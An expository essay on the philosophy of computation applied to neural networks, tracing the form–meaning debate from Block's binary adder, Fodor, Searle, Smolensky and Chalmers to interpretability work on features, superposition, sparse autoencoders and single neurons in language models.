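# Form, meaning and causally relevant features inside neural networks

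## Form and meaning in symbols, and what a neural network computes with

Each symbol in an adding machine has a form that the machine's parts can detect, such as a shape, a hole in a card or a voltage. It also has a meaning, in this case a number. According to classical theories of computation, a machine responds only to the form. Its answers are still correct because a designer matched the forms to the meanings in advance. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, fit this account less easily because they acquire their inner workings through training, without anyone matching forms to meanings. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the distinction between form and meaning applies to such networks at all, and about which of the two explains what they do.

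### The adding machine

Block (1995), in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes a simple adder for two binary digits. Binary notation has only the numerals '0' and '1', so the number two is written '10'. Inside the machine, each numeral is a voltage, say 4 volts for '1' and 7 volts for '0'. Both input voltages go to each of two small circuits, called gates. The AND gate outputs '1' if both inputs are '1', and '0' otherwise. The EXCLUSIVE-OR gate outputs '1' if the inputs differ and '0' if they are the same. The AND gate supplies the left digit of the answer, and the EXCLUSIVE-OR gate supplies the right digit.

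| Voltages in | Voltages out | Read as numerals | Read as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7 | 7, 7 | '0', '0' → '00' | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 7, 4 | 7, 4 | '0', '1' → '01' | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 4, 7 | 7, 4 | '1', '0' → '01' | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 4, 4 | 4, 7 | '1', '1' → '10' | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The gates in this circuit respond to voltages, not numbers, and the voltages determine which numerals come out. But the pattern that leads from numerals to numerals has the same structure as the pattern that leads from numbers to their sum. Block uses this isomorphism to explain how a device that manipulates numerals can add. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Block says that a "syntactic engine" drives a "semantic engine".

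The match depends on a choice of reading. If someone instead reads 4 volts as '0' and 7 volts as '1', every voltage in the table stays the same, but the old AND gate is now an OR gate and the machine outputs 1 for 0 + 0. The philosopher John Searle has argued that under some reading even a wall runs a word processor. Block replies that a reading has to fit every sum someone could have entered, not just the one the machine performed, a test that the adder passes and a wall fails.

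In standard philosophical terminology, a vehicle is the internal symbol, signal or activity whose function is to carry a content, and the content is the thing or condition that the vehicle represents (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, 2025). In the adder, a voltage is a vehicle and a number is its content. A symbol is a vehicle together with its content. A formal property is one by which a mechanism can sort vehicles without regard to what they mean, such as being at 4 volts instead of 7.

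Formal properties are more abstract than the underlying physics. Block describes an AND gate made of animals, in which a cat strains hard enough to open a third mouse's gate only when it sees two other mice. The animal AND gate and an electrical one classify their inputs in the same way. Contents can depend on the level of description. Block says the adder as a whole deals with numbers while its gates deal with numerals, since the EXCLUSIVE-OR trick works in binary but fails in decimal.

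### Three uses of "syntactic"

Writers on this subject call formal properties "syntactic", and the word causes trouble because it has two other common uses.

Linguists use the word "syntax" for the grammar of sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" is closer to it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report a large body of evidence that language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word, follow such rules. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's internal states made its verb agreement worse. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked at individual neurons, the small computing units of a network. They gave the open model Llama 3.1 8B pairs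 of openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how strongly it favoured "are" over "is". Holding all but about 200 neurons at their average values left this preference almost intact, while holding only those 200 at their averages almost eliminated it.

If those neurons carry the information that the subject is plural, then a grammatical property is the content of an internal state. The state's own form is a set of numbers in a computer. It is not itself plural, just as the word "red" does not have to be printed in red ink. So a model that represents "only syntax", in the linguist's sense, has states with meanings about sentences. The experiment leaves some doubt about exactly what these states mean, because the paired openings differ only in number. The neurons might register the number of the noun or merely make one form of the verb more likely.

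Programmers use "syntactic" for the code of a program, which is different from the form of a vehicle. Block gives the example of a program that multiplies m by n by adding m to zero n times. It works in Roman numerals as well as in binary, so the program doesn't determine the shape of the machine's numerals. Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) also separates the claim that having a mind is just having a program from the claim that the brain operates on the structure of inner sentences. The difference between code and form is even greater in neural networks, because the code that runs a network consists of instructions to multiply and add, and it is the same before training, when the output is gibberish, as it is afterwards. "Grammatical" is the clearer word for sentences, which leaves "syntactic" free for the form of vehicles.

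### What a trained network is

A neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A unit multiplies each input by its connection's weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. The units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

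A unit with two inputs, each with a weight of 1, is an AND gate if it outputs 1 when the weighted total exceeds 1.5 and 0 otherwise. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed such gates in 1943 as idealised models of brain cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* notes that a network of logic gates counts as a neural network whose activations take only two values. By that standard, the adding machine is a neural network. A language model is much larger and its activations vary continuously, but the difference that matters for meaning is that a designer chose every connection in the adder.

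Most language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vector at first reflects the token alone. Each layer then updates it in two steps. Attention gathers information from other tokens, weighted by how relevant they are. A block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each token's vector on its own. Neither step overwrites the vector; each adds its result to what is already there. Arora and colleagues write the update for layer *i* as

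r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r is the running vector, a the output of attention and m the output of the neurons. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

In "The keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last word, "cabinet", which is singular. If "are" still scores higher than "is", that vector must contain information from "keys". Attention must have moved it there, because no other component moves information between words.

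Training sets the weights by correcting errors. The network predicts the next token in a real text, a formula (the loss) measures how wrong the prediction was, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. Developers repeat this over up to trillions of words. To make a chatbot, they train the network further on sample conversations and people's rankings of its answers.

Nobody specifies during training what an activation should stand for. The loss measures only the outputs, so training can produce any internal arrangement that improves them. Someone who wants to know what 4 volts means in the adder can ask its designer, but there is no one to ask about a language model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes these activations as lists of raw numbers that a human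 reader cannot make sense of. The network's good performance does not show whether it contains states that work like numerals or produces sensible outputs without them.

In the 1995 essay, Block suggests how to look for symbols that nobody designed. In one sentence of the essay, a percent sign replaces the letter "e", and readers easily recover the letter from the sign's role in familiar words. On this view, a symbol's function gives it its identity. Block therefore recommends searching for symbols in a brain by first mapping the rational relations among its states of mind, then looking for physical aspects that play the matching roles. The same method would apply to a network, but it requires a way to divide the network into parts whose roles can be examined.

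### What researchers call a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this division. Its researchers try to explain a trained network's behaviour by the workings of its parts, which they usually call "features". The AI company Anthropic (2025) defines features as interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations. Most researchers in the field would accept that definition, but they disagree about what the building blocks are.

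Some of the disagreement is only about words. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from two founding papers of the field that use "feature" sometimes for a curve detector inside the network and sometimes for the curve in the picture. The detector is a vehicle, and the curve is its content. Williams and colleagues argue that treating the two as the same thing conflates research into what networks represent with research into which internal states do the representing.

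Researchers also disagree about the vehicle itself. The simplest candidate is the single neuron. Many researchers gave it up because neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for instance, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. The alternative to the single neuron was a direction, which is a fixed mixture of the activations of many neurons. For example, two neurons might each fail to track whether a subject is plural, although their sum does track it. The feature is then the sum, and a list of what each neuron responds to would miss it. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the general hypothesis that a layer encodes information as a weighted sum of feature vectors, one for each feature. Some proposed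 features are not straight lines. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025, on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that a model handles a counting task using manifolds, which are curved shapes in the space of activations.

In 2026, researchers again began to favour the neuron as a unit of analysis. Arora and colleagues found that neurons explained verb agreement as compactly as directions learned by a separate program, when they measured each neuron's activation before the MLP mixes the activations together. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* as units whose behaviour researchers can predict and summarise briefly.

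*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the output rather than what makes it fire. One neuron was active both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a prompt about John, the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it made the word "John" more likely. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a consistent effect. That effect is more relevant than the neuron's causes to the question of what later processing depends on.

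Even a full record of a network's activations may not settle how many features it has. An Alignment Forum post, *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*, describes a hypothetical network that sorts pictures of red and blue eggs and cubes. The network could be described as having two features (colour and shape), four (one for each kind of object), or as many as there are pictures. If there are only twenty pictures, all three descriptions fit. Williams and colleagues conclude from similar cases that a network need not have one true decomposition, and that the best choice depends on what a researcher wants to explain or control. That seems right, but the descriptions are not always equivalent. They can predict different behaviour for a new object, such as a red pyramid, and experiments can then favour one over another.

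Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the most minimal definition. They count any subspace of a network's activation space (a direction or a set of directions) as a feature, and treat whether it means anything as a separate question that needs its own evidence. This is an advantage when studying form and meaning, because Anthropic's definition partly settles that question in advance by requiring a feature to be interpretable.

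### The question and four answers to it

The question has two parts. The first is which internal properties of a network its later processing depends on. In the example of the keys, this means finding which property of the vector at "cabinet" raises the score of "are". Researchers can study this with probes, which read information from activations, and with interventions, in which they change activations and record the effects. The second part is whether those properties are matters of form, meaning or both. In the example, the property might raise the score purely as a pattern of numbers, or the fact that it is about a plural subject might also be part of the causal explanation. Experiments bear on this too, but the answer also depends on what one takes meaning and causation to be.

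One view is that only form affects processing, in a network as in an adder, and that meaning is an interpretation the processing happens to fit. A second view places form and meaning at different levels, with the rules of processing applying to the activations of single units and meaning belonging to patterns across many units. A third is that training gives a network its own formal symbols, which no engineer designed. These symbols are states that later layers sort by form, much as gates sort voltages. The last view is that meaning itself has causal effects, so an account that mentions only the network's numbers leaves out part of the explanation for its behavior.

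## The view that only form affects processing

The view that only form affects processing began as a theory of human thought. Its best-known statement is *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology*, by the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1980). Fodor assumes that having a thought means standing in some relation to an inner representation. Someone who believes that Marvin is melancholy and someone who hopes so have representations with the same content, but relate to them differently. Fodor then adds the formality condition, under which mental processes have access only to the formal, or non-semantic, properties of representations.

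Fodor calls a process formal if a theorist can specify it without mentioning semantic properties such as truth, reference and meaning. He concedes that this is not a definition, since nobody has a complete list of semantic properties, and resorts to a metaphor in which formal processes apply to representations because of something like their shapes.

### Why a mechanism cannot detect reference

The main argument for the condition is that causes act locally. A gate in Block's adder responds to the voltage that reaches it, but a symbol may refer to something far away or long gone. Fodor imagines a machine that answers baseball questions. When someone asks which National League pitcher had the most wins since Dizzy Dean, it types "Robin Roberts, who won 28". Whatever connects that name to the pitcher lies outside the machine. If Roberts had never existed but the machine's memory had held the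 same marks, it would have typed the same answer.

Whether a representation is true also makes no difference to processing. Around 1971 the computer scientist Terry Winograd wrote a program that seemed to move toy blocks about and discussed what it was doing, but there were no blocks. Winograd had set the program's memory to what it would have contained if the blocks had existed. Everything it recorded about its surroundings was therefore false, but this did not affect its processing.

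Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, lays out the general argument in two premises. The first is that only a thing's intrinsic physical properties, or properties that depend on these alone, can have effects. An intrinsic property is one that a thing could have in any surroundings. The second premise is that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's surroundings. The conclusion is that what a thought is about has no effects. Figdor objects that neuroscientists may classify some brain structures partly by their environment, in which case not all neural structure is intrinsic. A defender can accept this and still reply that two states differing only in their surroundings will affect the next step of processing in the same way. Whether it follows that meaning has no effects is a separate dispute.

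Fodor also argues from the explanation of behaviour. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he would not have wanted to if he had thought of her as his mother. To predict what he will do, one needs to know how he represents her, not just whom he represents. "Jocasta" and "my mother" refer to the same woman, and Fodor explains that the two representations differ in form, because it is hard to see how else they could differ in their effects.

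### How form can carry an inference

If processes detect only form, a difference in meaning can affect behaviour only when it comes with a difference in form. In *Why "Computing" Requires Symbols*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1984) explicitly requires the machine's state to have a distinct physical property for each semantic property that a rule depends on. That physical property must also cause what the machine does next. Block's adder meets this requirement, with voltages as the physical properties.

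Pylyshyn also requires the states to have parts. A finite list of transitions between whole states could not express the general rule for adding any two numbers. The rule has to specify how to turn one expression made of numerals into another, and the machine's states must have parts that correspond to the parts of those expressions.

The logical rule that lets one infer "P" from "P and Q" shows how the two claims work together. If "and" is written as "&" and every compound sentence has brackets around it, a machine can follow the rule by finding the "&" that lies inside only the outermost pair of brackets and copying whatever is between the first bracket and that "&". Given "((Ann admires Bob & it is raining) & the shop is shut)", it produces "(Ann admires Bob & it is raining)". The machine only has to count brackets and compare shapes, and it needs no information about Ann or the weather.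 Yet it never goes from a truth to a falsehood, because a sentence of the form "P & Q" is true only if both of its parts are.

Suppose that "&" sometimes meant "or". "P or Q" is true when P is false and Q is true, so the same copying operation would sometimes turn a true sentence into a false one. The rule is safe only if "and" and "or" have different shapes, as Pylyshyn requires. With enough rules of this kind, a machine could draw sensible conclusions even though no part of it responded to the symbols' meanings. Many philosophers considered this the first credible account of how a physical thing could reason. Searle accepts that programs work this way and concludes that running one is not enough for understanding.

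The copying rule inspects one sentence at a time, but much reasoning depends on more than one. Fodor's later book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) raises doubt about how much reasoning this kind of mechanism can cover. The doubt concerns what *Yes, it does*, a reply to the book, describes as "global properties", which a mental sentence has because of how it interacts with a larger set, such as a plan. For example, whether a new belief upsets a plan depends on what else is in the plan, not just on the shape of the belief. The doubt doesn't apply to the case of "P and Q".

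### Intrinsic form and role in a system

The account relies heavily on the word "formal", which critics have found to have more than one meaning. In *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, Devitt (1991) distinguishes a symbol's formal properties from its syntactic properties. Formal properties, in Devitt's usage, are intrinsic and physical, such as the outline of a letter or a pattern of switches. Syntactic properties are the symbol's role among the other symbols of a system, such as being a noun or a two-place predicate. Symbols can share one kind of property and differ in the other. For example, a spoken sentence and its written version have the same syntax but very different physical forms. Two identical printouts of "Dad is cooking" may also differ in syntax.

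This distinction poses a problem for the argument from local causes. If reference cannot have effects because it is a relation, then syntax seems unable to have effects either, since it is also relational. Kuczynski (2006), in *Two Concepts of "Form" and the So-Called Computational Theory of Mind*, goes further and argues that the computational theory fails on either reading of "form".

In a passage that Figdor quotes, Fodor answers that syntax is an abstract feature of shape, and that shape determines a symbol's effects much as a key's geometry determines which locks it opens. This requires every difference in syntax inside the system to come with a difference in shape. Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, gives a reason to expect this. An English sentence such as "Dad is cooking" is ambiguous because it could express either of two thoughts, but a thought has no further thoughts behind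 it to be ambiguous between, so an inner language would have no such sentences. If so, shape can stand in for syntax as a local property of the symbol.

Reference has no such stand-in, since the baseball machine's marks could stay the same while what they referred to changed.

Devitt also argues that the view fits inference but not perception or action. He agrees that inference, which leads from thoughts to other thoughts, depends only on syntax. But perception leads from the world to thoughts, and action leads from thoughts to the world. Seeing an echidna tends to produce thoughts containing one inner word, and seeing a platypus tends to produce thoughts containing another. Relations among inner words cannot explain why, because the explanation has to mention what triggers each word.

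Fodor answers such worries by distinguishing psychological laws from the mechanisms that implement them. Tall parents tend to have tall children, but the mechanism behind this law is described in terms of genes, not tallness. Likewise, the laws of psychology can be stated in terms of content even if the underlying mechanisms respond only to form. Devitt objects that the lower level must then describe perception and action in purely physical terms, so that level would include no psychology of either. Fodor's position still holds as a claim about mechanisms, because light reaches the eye as a physical stimulus, whatever reflected it.

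### One form with two meanings

In *States' rights*, a commentary printed with Fodor's essay, Block and Bromberger argue against the claim that thoughts differ in content only if they differ in form. If the inner language contained the form "bank", a system could apply one set of procedures to it during conversations about cheques and another during conversations about fishing. The form would stay the same while its content and effects changed with the state of the system.

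Fodor could say that the system has two forms, "bank₁" and "bank₂", and that the context supplies the subscript. Block and Bromberger anticipate this and answer that it makes the claim that only form affects processing nearly trivial. If any internal difference that alters a symbol's effects counts as a difference in form, no case could count against it.

In a published reply, Fodor accepts the subscripts but denies that they matter, because the formality condition requires only that theorists specify forms without mentioning meaning. As with any other theoretical entity, the number of forms depends on which theory best explains the evidence. This reply protects the formality condition, but it leaves Pylyshyn's claim untestable unless forms can be identified by something other than their effects on behaviour, as they can be with a voltmeter in the adder.

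Block and Bromberger also ask why "meaning" is on Fodor's list. The arguments about pitchers and missing blocks concern reference and truth, so they do not rule out that processes respond to some other aspect of meaning, such as the inferences a symbol takes part in. Fodor admits he has no argument on this point, and hopes that inferential role, truth and reference will together cover everything "meaning" was supposed to include. This concession matters because, if a symbol's inferential role is part of its meaning, a mechanism that responds to the symbol's form may also be responding to part of its meaning.

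### Whether form can be identified without meaning

Crane asks how anyone could tell which properties of a brain state are the syntactic ones. A brain state has many non-semantic properties, such as its temperature and chemical composition, and most of them have nothing to do with syntax. Fodor could say that the syntactic properties are those that make a symbol play its part in inference and intentional action, but these are themselves matters of content. For example, waving, saying "hi" and punching a friend playfully on the arm are all greetings because of the content of the states that cause them.

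Crane's main target is the philosopher Stephen Stich, who wanted a psychology with syntax and no content. Crane argues that without meaning, there is no way to tell syntactic structure from any other causal structure. As an example, Crane describes a railway in syntactic terms. Engines and carriages are the primitive elements, any engine with at least one carriage is a "well-formed" train, and the timetable supplies the rules. The description fits, but nobody would conclude that the railway has a syntax.

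Defenders answer that the mechanism can determine which differences count. *Miscomputing Individualistically* discusses a circuit whose voltages range up to five volts. One could treat the whole range as a single digit or split it at 2.5 volts into two digits. On the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic theory, the right grouping depends on the circuit's components and organisation. If the circuit's outputs do not vary with voltages in that range, the range is one digit, however anyone interprets it.

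This works less well when a mechanism's states can be grouped into digits in more than one way. For example, a device might have three voltage levels and output high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and middle otherwise. It is an AND gate if middle and low count as the same digit, and an OR gate if middle and high do. *In defense of the semantic view of computation* argues that because one system can carry out several computations at once, content helps determine which computation it performs. In *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology*, Dietrich likewise holds that a correct account of computation has to attribute content. A defender of the form-only view can reply that the device has three digits, and that AND and OR are partial descriptions of what it does with them.

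The reply seems right about how the device operates, but someone who wants to know what the device is for still needs to know what its digits represent. Crane's argument is about what makes a property syntactic. It does not show that meaning affects processing, and Crane says that one can accept the argument and keep the formality condition.

### What follows for a trained network

Every step in a transformer is arithmetic on activations and weights. No step involves checking whether an activation represents something true or what it refers to. The formality condition therefore holds, but it also holds for the same network before training and for a computer simulation of the weather, so it cannot explain what the trained network does well. Fodor's definition of computation also requires the processes to operate on symbols, which arithmetic does not guarantee.

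In a transformer, attention makes the vector for "bank" in a sentence about cheques differ from the one in a sentence about fishing, so the subscripts on "bank" in Block and Bromberger's example correspond to something measurable. But the vectors also differ between two sentences about cheques. If every numerical difference were a difference in form, the network would have nearly as many forms as contexts, and a rule would have nothing stable to apply to. For the network to have two symbols for "bank", later layers would have to respond in the same way to the various cheque vectors, and likewise for the fishing vectors, just as a logic gate responds in the same way to 3.9 and 4.1 volts.

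Pylyshyn concluded in 1984 that no connectionist device, meaning a neural network, could do the job, and later argued the case at length with Fodor. Yet Pylyshyn's paper also contains a reason for caution. An ordinary computer can be accurately described as a circuit, but only a description in terms of symbols explains how it does sums. By the same reasoning, a network that consists of arithmetic may also have symbols. A network that reliably goes from "P and Q" to "P" might have a single internal state for "and" that works the same way whatever P and Q are, or it might have many separate learned responses to familiar sentences. Both networks compute with numbers, but only the first has anything that corresponds to the "&" in the rule.

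## The view that form and meaning lie at different levels in a network

Anyone looking for an inner "&" assumes that any rules a network has apply to states that have meanings. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, have often denied this. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that exact laws hold only for single units, while everyday concepts such as coffee belong to patterns across many units. On this view a network has both form and meaning, but at different levels.

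### Smolensky's subsymbolic hypothesis

Smolensky starts from the difference between following instructions and having a skill. A physics student who has just learned that energy is conserved applies the principle step by step, and a conventional program can model the steps. An experienced physicist often sees the answer without going through them. Smolensky rejects the assumption, made by many cognitive scientists, that the experienced physicist's mind still applies rules made of the same concepts, only unconsciously. He does so partly because programs based on this assumption were too brittle to match human experts, and because it seemed impractical to write down common sense as rules.

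In Smolensky's alternative, the state of the intuitive mind is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and its knowledge consists of the connection strengths that determine how those numbers change. A concept has a distributed representation, which means that it is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts. Because the exact laws apply to units, any description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or only approximately true. Smolensky calls this the subsymbolic hypothesis, and compares the description in terms of units to quantum mechanics and the description in terms of concepts to classical mechanics.

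A simpler network would have one unit for each concept, and the strength of each connection would match how closely the two concepts are associated. Smolensky thinks such a network could model how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions. Traditional programs get their power from performing complex operations on items with simple meanings. A unit can do little more than add up its inputs, so a network's complexity has to come from the way meanings are spread over units.

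Smolensky uses an example from Pylyshyn to show what such a pattern might be like. A network's representation of coffee is what remains after subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. The remainder might include activity in units for hot liquid, for a burnt smell and for brown liquid touching porcelain. The porcelain comes from the cup, so starting from a can of coffee would leave a different pattern. The network therefore has no single pattern for coffee that recurs in every context. Context changes the distributed representation itself, whereas a printed word keeps its shape and gets its context from the words around it.

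The vectors for "bank" in a transformer also vary with context, which raised the worry that a network would have nearly as many forms as contexts. Smolensky answers that the patterns for coffee overlap across contexts, and that the parts they share have common effects. Approximately similar patterns can then count as the same form, roughly as identical printed symbols do.

This view is consistent with Fodor's formality condition. Smolensky agrees that a network's internal processes are as formal as symbol manipulation, since they do not depend directly on the state of the world. He and Fodor disagree about which items the formal processes apply to.

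### Chalmers's two levels

Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, sharpened the proposal by distinguishing every computational system's tokens from its representations. Tokens are the smallest items that the system's operations manipulate, and representations are the items that people interpret as meaning something. In a symbolic system, the basic representations are the tokens. For example, programs in LISP, a language long used in AI research, manipulate indivisible symbols called atoms, and the atom ELEPHANT stands for elephants. In a subsymbolic system, the tokens are smaller than the representations. A network's operations apply to units and connections, while its representation of an elephant is a pattern over many units.

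The distinction does not depend on hardware. A network that gives each concept its own unit is symbolic by this standard, and an ordinary computer that simulates a distributed network is running a subsymbolic model. Block's adder is symbolic too, because the voltage that a gate responds to also stands for a digit.

Chalmers holds that a single unit carries no meaning of its own, while Smolensky thinks that it has a meaning, but one too fine-grained to match an everyday concept. For example, a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built to form English past tenses represented "go" as a pattern over features of sounds, such as whether a rounded sound comes between a front one and a back one.

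### Searle's argument and the swap test

Chalmers used the two levels to answer Searle. In Searle's best-known thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in Chinese writing, and by following the rules the person passes back sensible Chinese replies without understanding any of them. Searle later reduced the point to three premises:

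1. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
2. Minds have semantic contents.
3. Computer programs are defined entirely by their formal, or syntactic, structure.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for having a mind.

Searle is talking about a kind of content that a thinker could have even as a brain in a vat, and connecting a computer to a camera could not supply that content. Chalmers therefore does not rely on the answer that a computer's symbols would acquire meaning if someone connected it to the world, so that ELEPHANT became active whenever an elephant walked past the camera.

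Chalmers instead questions the first premise. A neuron fires according to the signals that reach it, whatever those signals are about. At that level the brain follows rules that don't depend on meaning, yet it has contents, so the premise is false as it stands. Chalmers replaces it with a weaker one, that manipulating tokens is never enough to give those same tokens meaning. The weaker premise still applies to LISP programs, whose rules manipulate the very atoms that are supposed to have meanings. It doesn't apply to distributed networks, because their rules manipulate individual units, while meanings belong to patterns across those units.

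This blocks Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that the patterns mean anything. For that, Chalmers appeals to their internal structure. If a programmer swaps the codes for ELEPHANT and DOG throughout a LISP program, the program runs as before, because the codes serve only to tell one atom from another. Swapping a network's elephant and dog patterns, however, stops the network from working properly. Changing the weights to compensate would interfere with its other representations, which use the same units. Chalmers infers that the elephant pattern has a structure that reflects what elephants are like, unlike an arbitrary label. The network can therefore give a new animal a pattern similar to those of the animals it resembles, and respond to it appropriately.

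A LISP atom also has internal structure, since the computer stores it as a string of bits. Someone could therefore object that LISP is subsymbolic too, if the real computation happens among the bits. Chalmers replies that the computer always handles the bits of an atom such as ELEPHANT as a chunk, and that any other string would have worked equally well. In a distributed representation, however, each unit has its own connections and separately affects what happens next.

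The reply succeeds against the objection, but the swap test shows less than Chalmers needs. Renumbering the units in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, as long as their connections move with them. The elephant pattern could therefore have been a different list of numbers if all the other patterns had changed to match. An isolated swap disrupts the pattern's relations to other patterns. LISP atoms are also related to one another, for example by a stored statement that Clyde is an elephant, and Chalmers concedes that a defender of symbolic AI could find meaning in those relations. Searle would reject both proposals because, on his view, relations among meaningless items are only more syntax.

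### A condition that evidence can test

Chalmers's reply about bits also applies to networks. If LISP counts as symbolic because its bits only implement the atoms, then a network whose units only implement larger symbols must count as symbolic too. Chalmers accepts this, and counts a system as subsymbolic only if it cannot be redescribed as carrying out symbolic computation at a higher level. Smolensky also rejects the idea that networks merely implement symbolic programs, and admits that if it were true, the subsymbolic approach would be defeated.

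A network doesn't meet this condition just by using distributed patterns. A pattern over a thousand units would still be a symbol if later layers always processed it as a whole. A network fails the condition if someone can fully describe its processing in terms of a list of meaningful items. Interpretability researchers have been trying to compile such lists, although mostly for other reasons.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

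The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation of how a network could contain many features that do not correspond to individual neurons. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions if it tolerates some interference between them.

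Two neurons can store three features in this way if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, a measurement along its direction gives 1, and measurements along the other two directions give −0.5. A later neuron that outputs 0 for any negative total filters out the negative values. When two features are present, each measures 0.5, which is weaker but still usable. When all three are present, they cancel out, so the scheme works only if few features occur together.

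The first neuron in such a scheme might be active for all three features. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, in a network with two neurons, two features can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to both neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features.

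Superposition resembles Smolensky's picture because each unit takes part in many patterns. But a complete list of the overlapping features might provide the higher-level description that the subsymbolic hypothesis rules out, which would support Smolensky's opponents.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the best-known tool for finding these features. It is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. For an activation vector x, it calculates a strength for each of *m* candidate features, then tries to rebuild x from them:

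f = g(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here W, b and c contain learned numbers, and g is usually a function that turns negative values into 0. Each d is a learned direction, and each f is the strength of that direction in x. There are normally more directions than dimensions; Arora and colleagues used SAEs with eight times as many. In its classic form, training minimises this loss:

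L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the original vector. The second grows with the strengths, so minimizing it pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If training succeeds, the vector at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" becomes a sum of a few directions, perhaps including one that is active when the subject is plural.

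The sum does not reproduce the vector perfectly, so the list misses part of the network's processing. The list is also unstable, since what looks like one feature can split into several narrower ones. More seriously, the loss rewards any compact description of the activations, whether or not the network uses it. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that SAEs, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers therefore have to treat an SAE's list as a hypothesis and test it in other ways, such as by using a feature to steer the model.

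### What single neurons do

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed unreadable. Cammarata recalls that in a 2023 Anthropic study, the median neuron in a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure.

Cammarata's 2026 essay, presented as a working hypothesis, gives a very different estimate. Many neurons in recent models can have both positive and negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing. For instance,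 a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages.

The essay explains many odd combinations by how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model that supplied some of the classic evidence for superposition, with some standard improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300, the neurons of smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts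 that each neuron would respond to more unrelated things. This is good evidence about that model, but it doesn't show that limited size has the same effect in language models.

Whenever a neuron in a language model is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. That vector could have more than one meaning, since it could promote two unrelated words at once, but Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, found that this is rare. They also switched neurons off and moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

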